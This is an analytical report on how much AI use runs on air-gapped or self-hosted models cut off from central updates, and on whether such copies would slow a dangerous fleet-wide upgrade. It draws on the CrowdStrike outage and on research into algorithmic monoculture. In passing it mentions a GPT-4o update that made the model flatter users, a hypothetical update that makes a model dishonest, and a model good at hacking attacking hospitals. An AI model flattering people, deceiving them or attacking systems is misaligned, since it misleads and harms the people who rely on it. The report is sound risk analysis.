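Distrust of foreign suppliers is the most obvious pressure to cut AI off from central updates. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work, and in Cisco's survey 76% of organisations said that rules about where data must stay influence their decisions on AI hardware. But an organisation can often satisfy such rules by using a host in its own country. Government-backed projects outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of these projects. A French ministry that moves from an American host to a French one still gets central updates from its new host.

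Cost can favor either a company's own server or a hosted model. An agent may call a model 20 or 50 times to finish one task, according to Constellation Research, so a company with a steady stream of such tasks could save money with its own server. But hosted open-weight models are already cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, and a company would need to keep its own chips very busy to beat that price.

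Better small models would help self-hosters more. Tunguz describes a model with 118 billion weights that needs only as much computing power to produce text as one with 26 billion, so modest machines can give better answers. Tully and colleagues expect more models to run directly on phones. Most of those would not be cut off, because a phone's maker can replace a built-in model with a software update.

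In McKinsey's survey, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open models over the next several years. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports from Mozilla's data that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026, the month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If that figure, like the rest of Mozilla's usage data, comes from OpenRouter's traffic, it measures growth in hosted use.

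### What would lower it

The best open-weight models are becoming too large for private hardware. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one eight-chip H200 server even at four bits per weight, and neither would Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights according to Tunguz. Components are also scarce. Cyprus Mail reports that IDC blamed shortages for a fall in revenue from servers with ordinary x86 processors in early 2026. If memory stays expensive, a hospital that runs its own models has to bear the full cost, while a large host can spread it over thousands of customers.

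The share of AI use cut off from central updates could also shrink even as on-premises hardware grows, if customers buy products that the maker manages on their site. For example, a bank that wants its data to stay in the building could buy a connected Gemini server, which gets Google's updates, instead of maintaining an open-weight system itself.

Ordinary computing is also moving slowly out of companies' own data centres. According to Dubie, Uptime Institute's 2026 survey of more than 1,600 participants found that these centres handled 44% of companies' computing work, falling slightly below outside facilities' share for the first time. Uptime expects the in-house share to fall to 42% by 2028.

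Self-hosted use also has to grow very fast to keep its share. Tokens on Vercel's gateway rose by 59% in July alone. IDC (2026) expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $497 billion in 2026, about 56% more than in 2025, and it had earlier forecast growth above 30% a year through 2027. Deloitte's respondents expect on-premises and local deployments to nearly double by 2028. At IDC's growth rates, total spending would double by the end of 2027, so private hardware could double without increasing its share.

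### A range for 2029

The cut-off share will most likely be between 2% and 15% of all tokens in 2029, and the best guess is still about 5%. The upper limit is slightly higher than today's because open-weight use is growing so quickly that even a small self-hosted fraction could become significant. The best guess is unchanged because hosting providers are capturing most of that growth and the largest models are getting harder to run privately.

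A share near 15% would probably require cheaper memory and a small model good enough for most office work, so that an ordinary company could buy one server and stop paying a host. The share could be near 2% even without a decline in self-hosting, if hosted agents multiply and use far more tokens than private servers can supply.

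## Whether cut-off deployments slow a fleet-wide upgrade or only lag behind it

If only about 5% of AI use is cut off, it can do little to offset a sudden upgrade of the rest. Whether cut-off deployments could slow the upgrade depends partly on how long their copies stay unchanged and partly on whether those copies can improve without their makers' help, and deployments differ widely on both. In the table, a deployment has its own centre if one operator can change many copies of the model together, as the Pentagon's AI office can with Maven.

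| Deployment | Who can change the model | Update lag | Own centre | Local learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, hosted (for comparison) | Anthropic | none | Anthropic | none |
| Models on US classified networks | the agency, once the maker supplies a new version | 13½ months for GPT-4 in 2024, probably much less now | yes | possible with open models |
| Air-gapped Gemini | the site's operator, sometimes Google's own staff | at least 71 days, possibly over a year | one per organisation | reads local documents, but its weights stay fixed |
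| Nemotron, trained by an agency inside an air gap | the agency | depends on how soon the agency repeats its training | the agency | yes, but no public results |
| DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals | the hospital | three weeks at the fastest | rarely | some hospitals train their own models |
| Mistral's models at HSBC | presumably the bank | not public | the bank | none announced |
| Open-weight models on private servers | the owner | from one day to never | none | some owners train derivatives |

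At every cut-off site in the table, somebody could replace the model. Old models keep running because of approval requirements, cost and neglect, all of which can change.

### The brake argument

The argument that cut-off copies would act as a brake on a dangerous upgrade needs three premises:

1. The cut-off share is large.
2. The cut-off copies stay without the upgrade long enough to matter.
3. The danger grows with the share of AI that upgrades at once.

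The premise about size looks false, because even the top of the believable range is only 12% of tokens.

The premise about time is better supported. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best hosted ones, and most of the known lags in the table are weeks or months, so very few cut-off copies would change in the first week or two after an upgrade.

The copies that go longest without an update, such as those on abandoned Ollama servers, are probably used the least. Busier sites tend to have technical staff, and a very large upgrade would give them a strong reason to replace their models. The first Chinese hospitals to install DeepSeek R1 did so quickly, which suggests that institutions can move fast when they badly want a model, although installing a first model is easier than replacing one that other software depends on.

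### How long a delay a given share produces

A simple calculation shows how the share of cut-off copies and the length of their lag combine. Suppose a model has N copies on the day its maker releases an upgrade, and the danger depends on how many upgraded copies are running.

If no copies are cut off, all N change on the first day. If a share *s* is cut off, only (1 − *s*)N change that day. With 5% cut off, the jump is 95% of its full size.

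The connected fleet then keeps growing as companies install more chips. If it grows *g*-fold a year, it has (1 − *s*)N × *g*^*t* upgraded copies after *t* years. It reaches N copies when *g*^*t* = 1/(1 − *s*), and solving for *t* gives the delay in years:

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so *g* = 3 is a reasonable starting point. The delay is then about 17 days if 5% of copies are cut off, 35 days if 10% are, and 119 days if 30% are.

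In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while "agentic inference capacity", roughly the amount of work that AI agents could do on the installed chips, had grown 4.6-fold. The higher figure is a better value for *g* because it more closely reflects growth in the number of copies that can work at the same time. Using it shortens the delay for a 5% share to 12 days.

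Slower growth estimates don't change the delay much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the total in use would eventually grow at the same rate, and a 5% share would mean a delay of 20 days. A single maker's fleet can also grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which would mean a delay of about two weeks for the same share.

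The last column shows the most delay that is possible if the cut-off copies get the upgrade after 30 days.

| Cut-off share | Delay at *g* = 2.6 | Delay at *g* = 3 | Delay at *g* = 4.6 | At *g* = 4.6, if cut-off copies upgrade after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 17 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 40 days | 35 days | 25 days | 25 days |
| 30% | 136 days | 119 days | 85 days | 30 days |

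The model assumes that all copies are equally dangerous, that the cut-off share grows as fast as the connected fleet, and that the upgrade does not change *g*. If the new AI model needs more computing power per copy, fewer copies fit on the same chips and the delay gets longer. If it helps engineers write more efficient software, *g* rises and the delay gets shorter.

The formula gives the delay in reaching the size of the whole original fleet, so it assumes that the danger needs that many copies. This is the assumption most generous to the view that cut-off deployments slow an upgrade. If the danger needs only half that many, the connected fleet passes the mark on the first day whether or not anyone is cut off, and there is no delay. With 5% cut off, the only dangers delayed are those that need more than 95% of the original fleet, and it is hard to think of one.

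Cut-off copies might instead slow the learning that leads to an upgrade, because they add no experience to the pool. If the fleet learned in proportion to its number of copies, losing 5% of them would stretch 100 days of learning to about 105. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because the millionth copy in a job would, Patel expects, learn little that the others missed.

The exception is work that only cut-off copies do. Many doctors use hosted models, so a fleet could learn a lot about medicine without any private hospital server, but very little classified intelligence analysis happens outside classified networks. A hosted fleet might stay poor at that work while it improved at everything else, but that would not stop a general upgrade.

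### What happens when the stragglers upgrade

Suppose that 5% of copies are cut off, *g* is 4.6 and the cut-off copies get the upgrade after 30 days, the Pentagon's target. The connected fleet grows by about 13% in those 30 days, which leaves it with 8% more upgraded copies than there were copies in the whole fleet at the start. The cut-off copies then add about 5% to the total, and from then on there are as many upgraded copies as there would have been with none cut off.

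If the cut-off deployments instead take 14 months to upgrade, about as long as GPT-4 took to reach the intelligence agencies' Top Secret cloud, the delay is still only 12 days, because the connected fleet makes up the missing 5% just as quickly. But the longer lag delays more kinds of danger. A 30-day lag delays only dangers that need between 95% and 113% of the original fleet, while a 14-month lag delays those that need between 95% and about 600%, because the fleet grows to about six times its original size in that time.

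So leaving the cut-off copies unchanged for longer does not make up for their small share of the fleet. Even if they never change, each danger arrives at most 12 days later than it otherwise would.

A large cut-off share with a short lag would produce a substantial second jump in upgrades. If 30% of copies were cut off and all of them upgraded on day 30, the delay would shrink from 85 days to 30, and the number of upgraded copies would rise by 43% that day. This would take unusual coordination, because the cut-off sites have many different operators and timetables.

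Cut-off sites may matter even less than these figures suggest. A hospital that bought one server in 2025 probably still has one server 14 months later, while the hosted fleet has grown about sixfold. If none of the cut-off sites added hardware, their copies, originally 5% of the total, would add less than 1% to the number of upgraded copies once they were upgraded too.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

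The premise that danger grows with the share of the fleet upgraded at once is harder to test, because nobody has yet seen the kind of fleet-wide upgrade Patel describes. But ordinary software provides good evidence of what happens when one faulty update reaches many computers at the same time.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Falcon could handle 20 input fields, but the file supplied 21. When Falcon tried to use the extra field, it read outside its allotted memory and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the mismatch through. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

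Withdrawing the file did not restore the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again when they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft says the damage was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

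The losses were correspondingly uneven. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected a quarter of them. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. Six airlines together lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers, with 18 times the airlines' revenue, lost only $36 million. Per dollar of revenue, the airlines lost more than 400 times as much as the manufacturers. Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of outage and published its estimate within five days, so the total is rough, but the gap between industries would remain even if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

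Hospitals show the same concentration. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose internet-facing systems were scanned, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but some were down for more than two days. The scans cannot prove that CrowdStrike caused each failure, but one set of record-system connections that normally had about six failures a day had 128 on 19 July.

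### Why holding back a version did not help

Many CrowdStrike customers had tried to protect themselves by running an older release of Falcon, so that others would discover the faults in a new release first. The company let customers choose the latest release or either of the two before it.

That choice covered only the program itself. CrowdStrike also sent out what it calls Rapid Response Content, small files that specify new attack patterns for the program to look for, and it sent these to everyone at once. The faulty file was one of them. A customer two releases behind still received it if they ran Falcon 7.11, released in February, or a later version. Machines that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes did not receive it.

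Customers of hosted AI can make the same mistake. A bank that requests an exact model version keeps the same weights, but the host can still change the system prompt, filters and tools around the model. The bank may believe it has held back changes to the whole system when it has only held back changes to the weights. An air-gapped copy would not have received CrowdStrike's file, and it would not receive a bad change to a hosted model's filters either.

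CrowdStrike now sends such files to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, and it lets customers control when they receive them. Waiting an hour or two would have been enough in July 2024, because the fault appeared almost immediately. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was too flattering, so a site with a 30-day lag could have skipped that version too. But a lag doesn't protect cut-off sites from a fault that stays hidden until after they have installed the update.

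### Which systems, rather than how many

The outage is evidence against the simple premise that danger depends on the share of systems affected. Failures in less than 1% of Windows machines caused billions of dollars in losses, and the damage depended mostly on where those machines were. If danger from AI works the same way, the hosted 95% already includes more than enough hospitals, airlines and power companies for a bad upgrade to do great harm.

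Cut-off copies are few, but many of them are in places that matter, such as weapons laboratories, hospitals and banks. This gives the brake's defenders a better argument than their first one. By Parametrix's estimate, the six airlines bore about 16% of the loss, although they were a little over 1% of the companies. If just those six had been cut off from CrowdStrike's updates, the total would have been nearly a billion dollars lower.

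The comparison has limits. A crash harms the computers that receive the bad file and the people who depend on them, but a sudden gain in ability might also harm people who never received the upgrade. For example, a hosted model that had become very good at breaking into computers could attack a hospital whose own model dated from 2025. Being cut off protects a site from shared faults much better than from other people's capable models.

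### The case for a mixture of old and new copies

The best argument for cut-off copies is therefore about shared faults. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture*. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own staff would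 have ranked the remaining candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm is better off choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both relied on their staff. One condition is that, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

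Ten copies of a model face a similar problem when they vote or bet. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model trade against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. They then worked out how many independent forecasters the group was worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of copies and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, the group was worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. It got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy. Adding more copies hardly helps, because at this correlation the group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent forecasters, which is also about 1.4.

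On this reasoning, a hosted fleet of a million copies offers little more than one opinion, and a single model that makes different mistakes may be a more useful check than another million copies of the hosted one. This is an argument for having cut-off copies, even if there are only a few. Someone who suspected that an update had made a hosted model dishonest could ask an old copy the same questions and compare the answers. A hospital with its own server could also keep working if the hosted model went down.

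The fallback would mostly help the site that owns it. Private servers that handle 5% of the world's AI use could not take over the other 95%, and the operators of a classified network would not let an airline use it after the airline lost its own AI service.

### Is an old copy different enough?

The value of a copy that misses an upgrade depends on how much its errors differ from those of the upgraded copies, and several studies suggest that models from competing companies are more alike than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate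 models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and should have been rejected everywhere, so the simulation overstates the harm. It still shows that the models' choices are far from independent.

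Large commercial models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were later known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By Begin's formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Mixing small models from different families worked somewhat better in Begin's tests, where the correlation between families was 0.40 and a mixed group of ten was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

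These correlations depend on what the analyst counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured excess of agreement can almost vanish with a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. For example, if some questions are hard for all models, the models will fail on them together without any copying. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But whatever the cause of the shared failures, a model that fails on the same hard questions as another is little use as a second opinion.

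The harm from monoculture may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on the loss in a hiring market where employers share advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models. The result is also weak evidence about a fault that stops thousands of hospitals and airlines on the same morning, since a bad hiring decision means only that one employer misses a good candidate.

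An old version of the same model generally adds little variety. Two related Llama models in Kim's data, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But an old version does not have faults introduced by the latest update. The version of GPT-4o from before April 2025 shared most of its successor's errors about history and arithmetic, yet comparing the two could have immediately exposed the successor's flattery. Copies that have not been updated are therefore useful mainly against new faults, which arrive with fleet-wide upgrades.

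The maker can also keep an old version for comparison, as OpenAI did, and for most purposes that is cheaper and quicker than asking a hospital to test one. A copy outside the maker's control becomes valuable when people don't trust the maker or the maker has already deleted the old weights.

### When the old copy is too weak

An old copy also has to be good enough to judge the new one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result weakens as the shared algorithm improves. If the algorithm were perfect, the two firms would hire the two best candidates, and a second opinion from a weaker judge would only make their choices worse. An old model's independence is therefore likely to be less useful after a larger upgrade.

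A model frozen for 12 months also falls further behind the best models now than it would have in 2023. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year.

How much this lag matters depends on the task. A two-year-old model can still summarise patients' notes during an outage and show that its successor has begun to flatter people. It would be nearly useless for checking whether a model much better at programming had hidden a flaw in a long program, because it might not understand the code. People would want to catch that kind of flaw most of all after a sudden jump in ability.

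### Smaller fleets and sites that learn alone

Cut-off deployments break one large upgrade into several smaller ones, which gives some protection against faults that show quickly. But each smaller fleet can still change all at once. If the Pentagon approved a faulty version for Maven, every command that uses Maven would get the same fault, though the Pentagon would have had a few weeks beforehand to hear about problems elsewhere.

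Hospitals that install a new model weeks late benefit from the extra warning only if they test the model first.

The brake argument has a more serious problem if the upgrade is a method of learning rather than a better set of weights. Suppose a company works out how to make models learn on the job and includes the method in its next delivery to an air-gapped agency. The agency, which may already train an open model on its own reports, no longer has to wait for deliveries to get a more capable system, because its copy improves every working day. The delay formula no longer applies, since it assumes that a cut-off copy stays the same between deliveries.

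Such a site would probably learn more slowly overall than a hosted fleet, but it might move ahead in its own speciality because nobody else can learn from its reports. Two agencies that started with identical weights could have noticeably different models a year later. That would reduce monoculture, but a safety test on one agency's model would also reveal less about the other's.

If the model learned something dangerous, only the agency's own staff could notice, and they would have no other copy with the same experience to compare it with.
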